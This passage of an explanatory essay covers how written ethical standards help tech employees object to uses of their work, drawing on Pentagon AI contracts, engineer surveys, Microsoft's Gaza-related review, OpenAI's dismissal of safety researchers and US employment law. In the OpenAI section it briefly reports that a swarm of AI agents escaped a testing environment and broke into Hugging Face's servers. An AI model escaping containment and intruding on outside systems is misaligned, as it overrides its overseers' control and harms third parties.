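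The new language still prohibits only "intentionally" using the AI for domestic surveillance. Tillipman warns that compliance could then depend on how the Pentagon characterizes a task. An analyst might ask for a map of a foreign network, receive profiles of the Americans in contact with it, and call the profiles incidental. Turner's rule protects those Americans no matter how the agency got their data. Tillipman also reads the opening words, "Consistent with applicable laws", as leaving the interpretation to the Pentagon.

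OpenAI is better placed to notice a breach of its limits than Anthropic was, although Anthropic's prohibitions were clearer. OpenAI runs the AI only in the cloud, controls the "safety stack" of protections around the model, and has security-cleared engineers working with the Pentagon. Anthropic's limits were purely contractual. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company could not enforce them technologically or directly see how the Pentagon used its Claude models.

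Tillipman thinks the safety stack may be the most meaningful protection on paper, but asks which term would prevail if the stack blocked a lawful use. OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need AI running on the device itself, but a model in a distant data center could still choose the targets. Tillipman cites reporting that Claude, running inside a contractor's system, was generating proposed targets for the American campaign in Iran.

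### Why "all lawful use" hides a breach

When a contract lists the permitted uses, a customer who wants another one has to ask the supplier. Someone there has to answer, and an engineer who hears about the request can object. An "all lawful use" clause removes that warning because the customer never has to ask. With such a clause, the warehouse could match near-miss clips to its shift roster, and the camera team might not find out until a dismissed driver's lawyer contacted them.

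The only breach left is an unlawful use. The supplier could recognize one only if it knew what the customer did and the legal reasoning behind it, and both are likely to be secret in military work. As Turner understands it, Google's test for such projects is whether the benefits substantially outweigh the harms. Turner asks how Google can apply that test without knowing the uses. Managers had reassured staff that the Pentagon would get access only through an interface and would not receive the model itself. Turner guesses that the interface would run on military servers with no connection to Google, so Google still wouldn't see how the model was used.

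Amodei notes that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. If a contract prohibits only unlawful use, a supplier that saw an agency do this would have no breach to report.

Turner would accept the clause only if the company's general counsel and security-cleared reviewers could read the legal memoranda behind the intended uses, and a neutral auditor verified compliance. The memoranda would show only what the customer planned to do, so the company would still need monitoring to learn what the customer did. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have refused these terms, but argues that Google could then have declined the deal.

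### Objections to writing limits this way

People tend to design around precise rules. American accounting rules once required companies to treat a lease much like a purchase if the payments were worth at least 90% of the asset's value, so companies arranged leases with payments worth 89%. If Turner had required two minutes for each targeting decision, a contractor would probably have designed a system that allowed barely more than that.

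Turner avoids this by listing factors instead of thresholds and telling reviewers to resolve ambiguous cases in favor of coverage. That makes evasion harder, but it loses some of the usefulness of the camera team's 5%, because two honest review bodies could disagree about whether control was "appropriate". A company might do better to combine the two, setting a minimum time for each decision and adding a general duty, so that a system that met the minimum could still fail the general duty.

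Precise rules also become outdated. The plan for air-gapped systems assumes that engineers can remove dangerous abilities from a model so thoroughly that restoring them isn't worth the effort. Researchers may find easier ways to restore them, so Turner has reviewers check again each year before renewing a license. The two standards are harder to correct. They stay in force until Congress passes a law that is at least as protective, and Turner provides no ordinary procedure for correcting a mistake in them.

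Some critics think a supplier shouldn't set these limits at all. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. Gantt (2026), in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, agrees with Anthropic's limits and condemns the government's retaliation, but argues that in a democracy voters and their representatives must set such limits. Nobody elected Anthropic's leaders, and their successors could quietly drop the terms. Gantt also worries that private limits weaken the pressure for legislation. If the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits, nobody would have protested and Congress would have had less reason to act.

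Turner's framework only partly addresses this objection. The company can retire a standard once Congress has acted, but until then staff receive the override counts and voters don't. Publishing the counts would help and would reveal little about any particular contract.

The charge that a company's limit amounts to a veto is easier to answer. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. A company that won't sell its product for one purpose leaves the government free to buy elsewhere or pass a law. The California court thought that the Pentagon could choose another vendor but could not punish Anthropic for its views. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that an appeals court rejected the company's separate challenge under another statute in September 2026.

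This answer is weaker when the government can't easily switch suppliers. Tillipman cites reporting that commanders depended on Claude so heavily that the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. The complaint about a veto would have been much stronger if Anthropic had introduced its limits at that point. But its Pentagon contracts had never included the two uses, so the limits were already in place when the Pentagon came to rely on Claude.

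## How an employee uses a standard to object

In month seven, the warehouse asks the camera team for a safety score for each worker because its safety manager wants to find and retrain the drivers who keep appearing in near-miss clips. The product manager agrees to a trial, and an engineer opens a ticket that reads "Join clips to shift roster".

If the team had no written standards, the engineer might tell the product manager that the scores feel like spying. The product manager could reply that retraining careless drivers prevents injuries, which is the software's purpose, and that the customer's lawyers have no objection. The engineer could then do little more than repeat the objection, and by the third conversation colleagues may think the engineer is the problem.

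But the team did write a red line, "The software does not identify individual workers." The engineer can now ask how the scores would comply with it. The product manager might argue that they would, because the roster contains employee numbers and no names. That argument is plausible, since the team never defined "identify". But the team had talked to a driver whose former employer used safety cameras to decide whom to fire, and a score attached to an employee number would let this warehouse do the same. The red line doesn't settle the dispute, but they both signed it, so the product manager has to justify the feature under it.

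### Noticing the mismatch

Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, asked software engineers about ethical concerns they'd had at work and what they did about them. They surveyed 115 people in summer 2022 and interviewed 21 of them. The respondents had a median of 15 years' coding experience, and most lived in North America or Europe. Because the respondents volunteered for a study about ethical concerns, it can't show how common such concerns are, but it is very informative about what happens after someone has one.

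Seventeen respondents wrote about military uses of their work, 14 about privacy, 13 about advertising and 11 about surveillance of workers or citizens. One had worked on a system for "observing how well grocery stockers stayed on task" and worried about overwork and anxiety. Another feared that an employer would use low sales numbers to fire people unjustly.

These engineers noticed the problem without a written standard. A standard probably helps more with colleagues who would otherwise see only a routine task, as long as they can tell what the task is for. The shift roster ticket doesn't mention scores, so an engineer who joined last month might finish it in an afternoon without knowing what it's for.

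For *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), Olson, Fischer and colleagues surveyed 217 software practitioners recruited through an online research platform. Only about a third of those who answered said it was always clear how their code would affect users. Of the 181 who answered another question, 68 (38%) said their employer had asked them to contribute to software they considered unethical. The camera team could make mismatches easier to spot by requiring every ticket to include who asked for the change and how they want to use it.

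### Citing the clause

Managers in the study by Widder and colleagues sometimes welcomed ethical concerns about bugs. One engineer reported a suspected fault in safety simulations for construction cranes, and the company investigated thoroughly and traced it to a data entry error. Concerns about features were less welcome, because a manager or client had asked for the feature. Objecting to an entire product or to the company's reason for existing was harder still. An engineer at a payday lender saw no point in raising a concern that amounted to asking the founders to shut down.

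When a feature crosses a red line, the engineer can treat it more like a bug. The scores depart from what the team agreed to build, so the engineer can report them much as they would any other departure from the specification.

Without a written standard, people often look for a more acceptable reason to object. One machine-learning researcher worried that a face-recognition project could lead to surveillance. The researcher persuaded managers to switch from identifying people in pictures to checking whether two pictures showed the same person, partly by arguing that the team had too few people for the harder task. That argument would have stopped working as soon as the company hired more people.

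The camera engineer may be tempted to rely on a similar argument, that the scores are inaccurate. In testing, the software missed 2.5% of hazards by day and 9% at night. If a day driver and a night driver each had 200 near-misses, it would record about 195 for the day driver and 182 for the night driver, so the night driver would wrongly look safer. The engineer should mention this because the customer needs to know it. But if this is the engineer's only objection, the warehouse can buy better cameras and ask again, and the scores would then be accurate but still identify workers.

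Citing a standard doesn't always help. Another interviewee quoted their organization's code of ethics while trying to get senior managers to stop a job-matching app that did too little to vet employers. After the interviewee raised a concern, a director told them their career in the aid sector was more or less over. Managers can easily agree with the principle in a general code and still carry on with the app. The camera team's red line leaves less room for that, but the team will first have to agree on what "identify" means.

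### Recording the facts and getting a written answer

The engineer writes a short note to the colleague who owns the red line:

> On July 6 the warehouse asked for a safety score for each worker. To calculate it, we would have to match clips to the shift roster. Our first standard is that the software does not identify individual workers. Does this feature meet it? Please reply in writing by July 13.

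The engineer attaches the customer's request, the ticket and the current version of the standards to the note. The note leaves out the engineer's suspicion that the warehouse wants to dismiss people, because nobody has evidence of that yet. The engineer also keeps the note and attachments in the company's own systems, because forwarding customer documents to a private account would give the company a reason to discuss the engineer's conduct instead of the feature.

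The written answer matters because people can agree with an objection and still do nothing about it. Widder and colleagues interviewed an engineer who had worked on a workplace compliance app. The engineer's boss wanted to see where people were "all the time", although most had installed the app on their own phones. The engineer suggested turning off the tracking whenever someone left the site. The boss agreed that the company couldn't monitor people's comings and goings, but rejected the fix as too much work. If they had already agreed on a red line against tracking people away from the site, the work the fix required would have been a reason to drop the feature.

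The usual weakness at this stage is that the owner can't act on the answer. According to Stack Overflow's *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it* (2022), the "owners" of AI ethics in companies often can't refuse a client or stop a project, because someone far above them decided to build it long before the review. The camera team's owner, also an engineer, can find that the scores break the red line but can't refuse the customer, so the finding has to go automatically to somebody who can.

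The owner can also fail to reply, so the camera team could agree to stop work on the feature if a week passes without an answer.

### An honest amendment

If the owner replies that the scores would identify workers, the team could offer the warehouse a score for each aisle and shift instead. These scores would still show the safety manager where to put a mirror or move a crossing. If the warehouse insists on individual scores, the team can refuse, amend the red line, or leave it to the head of product to order an override.

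An amendment might read, "The software does not identify individual workers, except to show workers their own clips for training." Before adopting it, the team would go back to the warehouse workers it talked to at the start, including the two from the night shift. Every signer would then have to agree, and they would have to record their real reason on the page, including any extra money the warehouse offered. The team would also have to change its contract with the warehouse, and could add a ban on using the clips to discipline workers.

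This could still be a bad decision. The team can't see what the warehouse does with a clip once a supervisor has watched it, and a worker might reasonably distrust the ban. But anyone who reads the page can see what the team gave up and ask whether it was worth it.

Ignoring the red line would take less effort. The team could call the scores "operator analytics", use employee numbers, describe the first version as a pilot and never mention the page. The promise on the page would then no longer be true, and engineers who joined later might repeat it to workers in good faith.

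Under the team's rules, a single signer can block an amendment, but the head of product can order an override alone, so a head of product who can't get ten signatures will probably override. This is less of a problem than it seems, because the override covers only one feature and has an executive's name on it, and the red line still applies to the next request.

### Escalating

Olson and colleagues asked follow-up questions to the 123 people who had reported ethical issues in their employer's software, and 61% felt their opinions on the issues had been valued. About a quarter said they could rarely or never intervene, and 19% rarely or never shared their views with more senior colleagues. When people did share their views, 27% said this rarely or never influenced the product.

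Women were more likely than men to take their views to senior colleagues and to feel valued. Black respondents were more likely than white ones to feel valued and to report that their views had influenced the product. Olson and colleagues conclude that marginalized practitioners are better able to deal with ethical issues, but their sample can't really support this. White men from richer countries and Black women from poorer ones each made up about 28% of it, so nobody can tell whether the differences come from gender, race, region or the kinds of companies respondents worked for.

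People who spoke up more often also reported more influence, with a correlation of 0.585. Their persistence may have worked, but it is equally possible that people speak up more where managers already listen. The correlation therefore isn't strong evidence that speaking up would work for an engineer with a hostile manager.

A standard set in advance gives an employee someone to take an objection to. The camera engineer can pause the release, and the head of product must then fix the feature or sign an override. This fails if the head of product promised the scores to the customer. Anthropic anticipated a similar problem in the October 2024 version of its scaling policy. Staff could anonymously report breaches to the officer responsible for the policy, and the company promised a way to send reports about that officer to the board.

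The atmosphere at work affects escalation, and written standards can do little about that. Respondents told Widder and colleagues about hostile managers and about executives who suggested that discussing ethics was a waste of time. But some found it harder to object to a boss they liked. One interviewee said remote work had made objecting easier because, at a distance, they cared less about the manager's opinion.

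Going over a manager's head to the client can be especially risky. An engineer noticed that a client's plan to round down GPS coordinates would wrongly deny some people flood insurance, and suggested flagging properties near a boundary for further checks. The client said she didn't care. The engineer quit after their manager reprimanded them for speaking out of turn and threatened to fire them if the work didn't get done.

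Andrew Duca, a software founder, suggests in IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) that employees find colleagues with the same doubts so that they don't look like complainers. The camera team's page makes such colleagues easier to find, because ten people have already signed it and the engineer only has to ask them whether they stand by it.

### Refusing the task

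Suppose the head of product signs the override and assigns the scores to the engineer who objected. Many developers would do the work. IT Brew describes a survey of 421 developers by researchers at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, in which 74% said they would implement a feature that restricted certain human freedoms. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Developers might act differently at work than they said they would in the survey, but there is little reason to think more of them would refuse when their salary depends on it.

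Some engineers in the study by Widder and colleagues refused in secret. One had to build a system for getting around spam filters and deliberately built it badly. Another pretended to finish the task. Secret refusal is understandable when someone sees no other option, but it leaves no record of an objection and can hurt the people the engineer wants to protect. If the camera engineer sabotaged the scores, the warehouse might retrain or dismiss the wrong drivers.

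Others refused openly. An engineer working on hospital software told a manager, "I'm not going to put patients' lives at risk", and dared the manager to write them up or fire them. Management then reconsidered whether it needed the rushed update. Another interviewee thought such ultimatums worked better when several people gave them together, because management can't do without a large part of its staff.

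Moving to a different project is a less dramatic way to object. One respondent wrote, "I didn't kill the project, but I also didn't contribute to it," and credited the move to seniority and a wide choice of other projects, which a junior engineer at a company with one product doesn't have.

Money was the most obvious obstacle. Respondents mentioned families, high prices and needing the job to survive, while people who had acted on their concerns mentioned savings, few debts or parents who would take them in. One had inherited life insurance money and no longer needed the paycheck. Immigration status made things worse for some. An interviewee explained that Indian engineers on H-1B visas, which allow skilled foreigners to work for a US employer, often have to find another job quickly or leave the country, so they take whatever is available.

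Raising a concern could also be miserable. The engineer who quit over flood insurance left multiple jobs for ethical reasons, and recalled vomiting in the parking lot before work. Written standards may make an objector less isolated, but they don't replace lost income.

### What a right to refuse would add

US law gives most employees little protection for refusing lawful work, so their employer's promises matter a great deal. One respondent in a study by Widder and colleagues described a company policy that "nobody has to take part in any software projects involving military use". Under this policy, an employee can decline a military project without proving that it is wrong or having the seniority to negotiate a transfer. The company can still do the project with other people.

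Larger companies have tended to offer a weaker option, a transfer to other work. When Microsoft defended its bid for a Pentagon cloud contract in 2018, its president, Brad Smith, wrote that the company would support employees who wanted to move to another project or team. Rob Howard, a software developer and chief executive, told IT Brew that many organizations will reassign people who object to a project. But an employee who asks for a transfer depends on a manager to find one, and may have to keep working on the project in the meantime.

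Staff at Google DeepMind in London began organizing through the Communication Workers Union in 2025, partly over sales to militaries, and have demanded a right to refuse work on moral grounds. The AI principles that Google published in February 2025 do not include this right, and Google never adopted Alex Turner's framework, which would have granted a limited version of it.

For the camera team, one more line on the page would be enough: "Nobody has to work on a feature that breaks one of these standards, and refusing won't affect anyone's pay, review or job." The head of product would have to sign it too, because the team can't make that promise by itself. Employees could use the line only after the owner found that the feature broke a standard. That should ease a manager's worry that people will use it to avoid dull work, since getting a finding takes a lot of effort.

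### Going outside: Microsoft in 2025

Microsoft's terms of service prohibit customers from using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. During the war in Gaza, some employees protested the company's work for the Israeli military. In May 2025 Microsoft said it had found no evidence to date that the military had used its cloud or AI products to target or harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers.

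On August 6, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft hired a law firm, Covington & Burling, to review the report. On September 25, Smith told staff that the review had found evidence supporting parts of it. Microsoft disabled some of the storage and AI services it provided to a unit of Israel's defense ministry, but continued other work with the Israeli government. According to The Guardian, Unit 8200 had already moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data center in the Netherlands.

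The written standard clearly mattered here, because Microsoft could decide whether a customer was breaking terms that applied to every customer without taking a position on the war. Smith presented the decision that way. But the standard had been in force all along, and the company acted only after journalists published what their sources knew. Reviewers looked at Microsoft's own business records and not at the customer's data, because the company had also promised its customers privacy. An employee who suspected a breach would have had the same difficulty proving it.

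Having a standard on their side gave the employees who protested little protection. In late August, a month before Smith's announcement, Microsoft dismissed four of them over protests at its headquarters, citing serious breaches of company policy. Two of the four had taken part in a sit-in at Smith's office. Earlier that year, Microsoft had dismissed employees who had interrupted company events.

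An employee can be right about a breach and still break the rules on how to object, and an employer will usually find it easier to decide whether the employee broke those rules. It's hard to say how much the protests contributed to the outcome. They kept the issue in public view, but Smith credited the newspaper's reporting. In November 2025 Microsoft added an option to its internal reporting portal that lets employees raise concerns, anonymously if they wish, about how customers use its technology. If the option had existed in the spring, it would have given the dismissed employees a clearer way to object, but not access to Unit 8200's files.

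### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The dispute at OpenAI was over the rules for talking to outsiders. In July 2026 a swarm of the company's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, was METR's technical point of contact.

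On October 1, CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reported OpenAI's explanation for the departure of Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. A spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed that the three mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". The company later said they had violated "clear policies" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI did not publish the details.

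Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They write that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented, that "internal policies were being developed in real time", and that Korbak made every effort to follow the policies as they stood. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. They say Balesni coordinated this work with board members and top executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. The three also deny leaking information about OpenAI's models to the press.

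Each of them reported a different explanation from the company. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak was told in a meeting, not in writing, that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak said. Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By Wang's account, OpenAI had granted her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and when she opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. Balesni recalled hearing that OpenAI had lost trust in him for "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". That quotation comes from *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary Koch wrote with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah that firmly takes the researchers' side.

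Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not released its evidence and the researchers are describing their own conduct. Both accounts could also be partly true. A company can have clear policies on confidential documents but no settled policy on what an employee may tell an evaluator during an investigation. In 2024, OpenAI had published a policy on raising concerns, which prohibits retaliation and provides an anonymous hotline. Such a policy is more useful to someone who wants to report a problem than to someone whose job involves exchanging information with outsiders every week.

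None of the three was objecting to a particular product because it broke a red line, so the case is weak evidence of how OpenAI treats that kind of objection. It does show why a company should settle its rules for contact with outsiders before an emergency. When METR arrived, OpenAI could have written a page listing what Korbak was allowed to share, who had to approve anything else, and how to record the approval. OpenAI could then have pointed to the rule if Korbak broke one, and Korbak could have produced the approvals if not.

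A written reason for each dismissal would also have helped. The researchers warn that if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, everyone at OpenAI has to guess what is allowed. They asked the company for clear rules on working with outside safety groups. Their former colleagues have good reason to want such rules even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three. People who can't tell which conversation got someone dismissed will probably avoid all conversations with those groups, including those the company wants them to have.

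The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to restrict outside evaluators. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators access much like an employee's. In November the company announced a pilot program that appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This doesn't show that the program was connected to the dismissals, but evaluators with less access will depend more on employees who are willing to talk to them.

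### Resigning

Engineers in the study by Widder and colleagues usually resigned only after they had stopped believing that anyone would act or managers had rejected their compromises. Many suspected that resigning would change nothing. One declined a contract and saw the company hire someone else, then wondered whether it would have been better to take the job and do it badly. In *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a study of computer science students' job searches in Canada and the United States, many students gave the same reason for not turning down a job at a company they had concerns about, arguing that it would simply hire someone else.

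A project often continues after an employee resigns, but not always. A contractor interviewed by Widder and colleagues heard that a client had canceled the project after the contractor quit. Another engineer, who had been the only competent software developer on a project, doubted that it could have continued without them. A resignation seems most likely to stop a project that is small or already in trouble. The safety scores are a minor feature and the team has ten people, so somebody else could build them within a few weeks.

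If the camera engineer does resign, the page still has some use. The engineer can give the date on which the head of product overrode the first standard in the resignation letter, and the nine people who remain can check this. The engineer can then use job interviews to learn about the next employer's ethics, as one former defense engineer now does by asking about projects and products. A candidate could also ask to see the team's standards, and then ask when somebody last used one to object and what happened to that person.

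## What legal force the standards have

Suppose the head of product had dismissed the camera engineer for refusing to build the safety scores. Under at-will employment, the usual US rule, an employer may dismiss a worker for any reason the law does not forbid, and no general law forbids dismissing someone for holding the company to its own ethics. The signed page would help prove why the engineer refused, but to win a lawsuit, the engineer would have to connect the page to something that courts or government agencies already enforce.

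### Public policy and professional codes

Most states let employees sue an employer that fires them for a reason that violates public policy, such as refusing to commit perjury. The leading case on whether a professional code can express public policy is the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980).

In 1975 Grace Pierce was the only medical doctor on a team at Ortho developing a liquid drug to treat diarrhea in infants, children and elderly people. The formula contained saccharin, which some people then suspected of causing cancer. The team agreed that the formula was unsuitable for the United States, and an alternative might have taken about three months. By late March, everyone except Pierce had decided to go ahead with it, apparently because the marketing division told them to. Pierce objected in a memo and told her supervisor that continuing would violate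 the Hippocratic oath. The supervisor took her off the project, and she resigned in June, believing that the company was demoting her. In deciding her lawsuit, the court assumed that Ortho had dismissed her over the dispute.

The court gave employees a new right but ruled that it didn't protect Pierce. Employers in New Jersey may not dismiss someone for refusing to violate "a clear mandate of public policy", and a professional code may sometimes contain such a mandate. But the oath's general promise never to do harm did not specifically prohibit laboratory research, and Ortho couldn't test the drug on people without approval from the Food and Drug Administration. Pierce had also called saccharin controversial, not dangerous. The court feared "chaos" if one doctor could decide, as a matter of conscience, whether research continued.

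This reasoning is discouraging for anyone who objects early. The court said that unethical conduct need not be imminent before an employee may refuse, yet it gave heavy weight to the fact that Pierce's work could not yet have harmed anyone. Changing the formula would also have cost Ortho the least at that stage. A dissenting judge listed four sets of medical research guidelines that Pierce might have used, including the Declaration of Helsinki. The majority replied that Pierce hadn't relied on any of them. An objector should therefore cite the most specific text available, preferably in the first memo.

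Diana Mariani, an accountant, did better in the Colorado Supreme Court in *Rocky Mount. Hosp. & Med. Serv. v. Mariani* (1996). She had complained repeatedly about the accounts of her employer, the health insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Colorado. She testified that her supervisor threatened to fire her unless she could quantify concrete benefits of a proposed merger, for documents that would eventually go to the state's insurance regulator. The company dismissed her in 1991, citing a restructuring.

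Mariani relied on a rule of the Colorado State Board of Accountancy that forbids accountants to misrepresent facts knowingly or subordinate their judgment to others. The court accepted the rule as public policy and ordered a new trial. The court said a rule qualifies only if it serves the public and not just the profession, concerns more than technical matters, and clearly directs people to act or not to act in a particular way. Judges must also weigh the public's interest against the employer's need to make legitimate business decisions.

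The software engineering code would pass the first of these tests, since it puts the public first. It would have trouble meeting the requirement for clear direction, because many of its clauses are broad and some apply only "as appropriate". It is also weaker because two private societies wrote it, whereas Colorado's legislature created the accountancy board, which can discipline the accountants it licenses. A software engineer who holds a state engineering license could make a much better argument by citing the licensing board's rules instead.

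Even a respected professional code may set standards for employees but not for their employer. In the New Jersey Supreme Court's *James Hitesman v. Bridgeway, Inc* (2014), a nurse complained about infections in the nursing home where he worked, contacted health officials and gave partly redacted records to a television station. The home fired him, and he sued under the state's whistleblower statute, citing the American Nurses Association's code, the employee handbook and the home's statement of residents' rights. A jury found the employer liable but awarded no damages, and the higher courts threw out the verdict. The nursing code directed nurses to report bad care, but neither it nor the home's own documents contained a standard for how a nursing home should control infections.

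Most of the software code likewise covers engineers' conduct but not their employers'. The most promising case would probably resemble Mariani's, with an engineer fired for refusing to falsify a safety test that a regulator will read. Refusing to build individual safety scores would be much harder to defend, and the camera team's red line wouldn't help, because a company's private promise isn't public policy.

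A professional code can still strengthen a claim that rests on a statute. The court in Hitesman's case discussed an earlier case in which a pharmacist alleged that a grocery store broke the law by closing its pharmacy while the rest of the store stayed open. The pharmacists' code mattered in that case because it also governed the employer and supported state pharmacy law. The camera team could note beside each red line any law that supports it. For example, if the scores used face recognition in Illinois, the state's biometric privacy act would require the workers' written consent.

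Some states accept only statutes and constitutions as sources of public policy. According to the New Jersey Courts' model jury instructions, the judge decides whether a clear mandate of public policy exists, so a case can end before any juror sees the engineer's memo. An employee who wins in New Jersey can recover damages, including punitive damages in a suitable case.

### Handbooks and disclaimers

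Pierce never alleged that Ortho had broken a specific promise to her, and the court did not rule out such a claim by other employees. Five years later the same court considered one in Woolley v. Hoffmann-La Roche. In April 1978 Richard Woolley, an engineering manager, submitted a report on piping problems in one of the company's buildings. The company asked him to resign about a month later, and fired him that July after he refused. Woolley had no written employment contract, but the company stated in its manual that it would dismiss people only for cause, and described the procedure. The court held that such a promise could bind the employer.

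It also explained that employers could avoid this result by stating prominently that the manual contains no promises and that they remain free to fire anyone, with or without good cause. Many US handbooks now contain such a disclaimer. Courts can still refuse to enforce one hidden in small print, but a clear one that the employee has signed usually defeats the claim.

The camera team could add a line to its page saying that refusing to work on a feature that breaks a standard "won't affect anyone's pay, review or job". A court is more likely to enforce that line than a general commitment to ethics, because the court can tell what it promises and when the company has broken it. But a promise signed by the head of product may not bind the company, since handbooks often say that only the chief executive can change an employee's at-will status, and only in writing. The team should ask for the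 chief executive's signature or have the company put the right to refuse in employment contracts.

An employer can also withdraw a policy. In Asmus v. Pacific Bell (2000), the California Supreme Court ruled that a company could end a job-security policy with no fixed duration if the policy had been in force for a reasonable time and employees received reasonable notice and kept the benefits they had already earned. A right to refuse that lasts "until this product's final release" is therefore safer than one with no stated end. Courts usually award compensation for lost pay when a company breaches a contract, and they rarely order it to take someone back.

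### When employees protest together

The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. It doesn't cover supervisors, which could exclude a senior engineer who directs other people's work. An employee who objects alone is generally protected only if they are speaking for colleagues or trying to bring them together, so the nine other signatures on the camera team's page would help an objector on that team.

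The act protects people's interests as employees, and objections to a product may have little to do with those interests. During a contract dispute, technicians at a television station in Charlotte, North Carolina, handed out leaflets attacking the quality of the station's programs without mentioning the dispute. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld their dismissal for disloyalty. Engineers who publicly condemn their employer's product without connecting their criticism to working conditions run a similar risk.

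The camera team has a better argument than most because the safety scores would affect warehouse workers' jobs. In Eastex v. NLRB (1978), the Supreme Court confirmed that employees may also act in support of people who work for other employers, so a joint letter opposing the scores could qualify as mutual aid. A letter against selling face recognition to a foreign army would be less connected to anyone's working conditions. But employees in either group could demand a right to refuse the work, because the tasks an employer can require and the penalties for refusing them are working conditions.

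Legal protection also depends on the form of the protest. The act doesn't usually protect employees who stay at work on full pay and refuse only the tasks they dislike, so the engineers would be safer writing a letter or walking out together than leaving one ticket undone. It also doesn't protect people who occupy the employer's premises, which is a serious problem for anyone planning a sit-in like the one at Microsoft. Employees must bring their complaint to the National Labor Relations Board, normally within six months. The board can order reinstatement and back pay, but not punitive damages.

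### How SB 53 makes a company's promise enforceable

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further than any of these older rules, though for very few companies. It applies to developers of AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to AGORA's archived copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

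The words "comply with" turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty. Suppose a company's framework promises that outside experts will test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons. If the company skips the test to meet a launch date, it has broken state law, even though legislators never required that test. An employee with reasonable cause to believe this happened can report it to the state's attorney general, and the law forbids the company to retaliate. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, considers the wider range of problems that employees can report to be the law's major success.

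The statute gives additional rights to "covered employees", whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken the law. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel, tell them every month what the company is doing about their report, and inform directors of reports every quarter. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Employees who win can recover legal fees, and a judge can intervene before the case is decided.

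SB 53 has no provision on refusing work, but an older California law protects employees who refuse to take part in breaking a state statute. Breaching the framework now violates a state statute, so an engineer could argue that the older law protects refusing to work on a release that skips a promised test. The engineer would probably have to show that the release would actually breach the framework, so a reasonable but mistaken belief might not be enough.

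The whistleblower protection has large gaps. A catastrophic risk means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. LawAI points out that a danger to 49 people apparently wouldn't count. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, late amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower rules and cut the maximum penalty for most violations from $10 million to $1 million. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports critics' complaints about these changes. The fine for retaliation is only $10,000, although the employee can sue for much more.

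Protection also depends on who receives the report. The statute covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It does not list journalists or outside evaluators such as METR, so it would offer little help to someone fired for talking to them.

SB 53 also doesn't cover most of the red lines that employees have fought over. Its definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include mass surveillance, and it excludes lawful federal activity. The statute doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, so it might not affect an "all lawful use" clause in a Pentagon contract.

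### What the EU and Congress have done

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects a much wider group, including contractors, job applicants, former employees, and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. It also protects some disclosures to the public, for example when the authorities fail to act on a report or the danger is imminent. Since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks.

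But the directive protects reports about breaches of EU law, not of company ethics policies. If a developer skipped a safety test it had promised, an employee who reported this would have to argue that it also breached the developer's duty under the AI Act. SB 53 makes that argument unnecessary by requiring the developer to follow its own framework.

No US federal statute does the same. Congress has not enacted the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with bipartisan support. The bill would protect contractors as well as employees, and let them report substantial dangers to public safety without meeting a threshold of 50 casualties. By October 2026, New York and Illinois had joined California in passing state laws on safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

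### Accusations against OpenAI under SB 53

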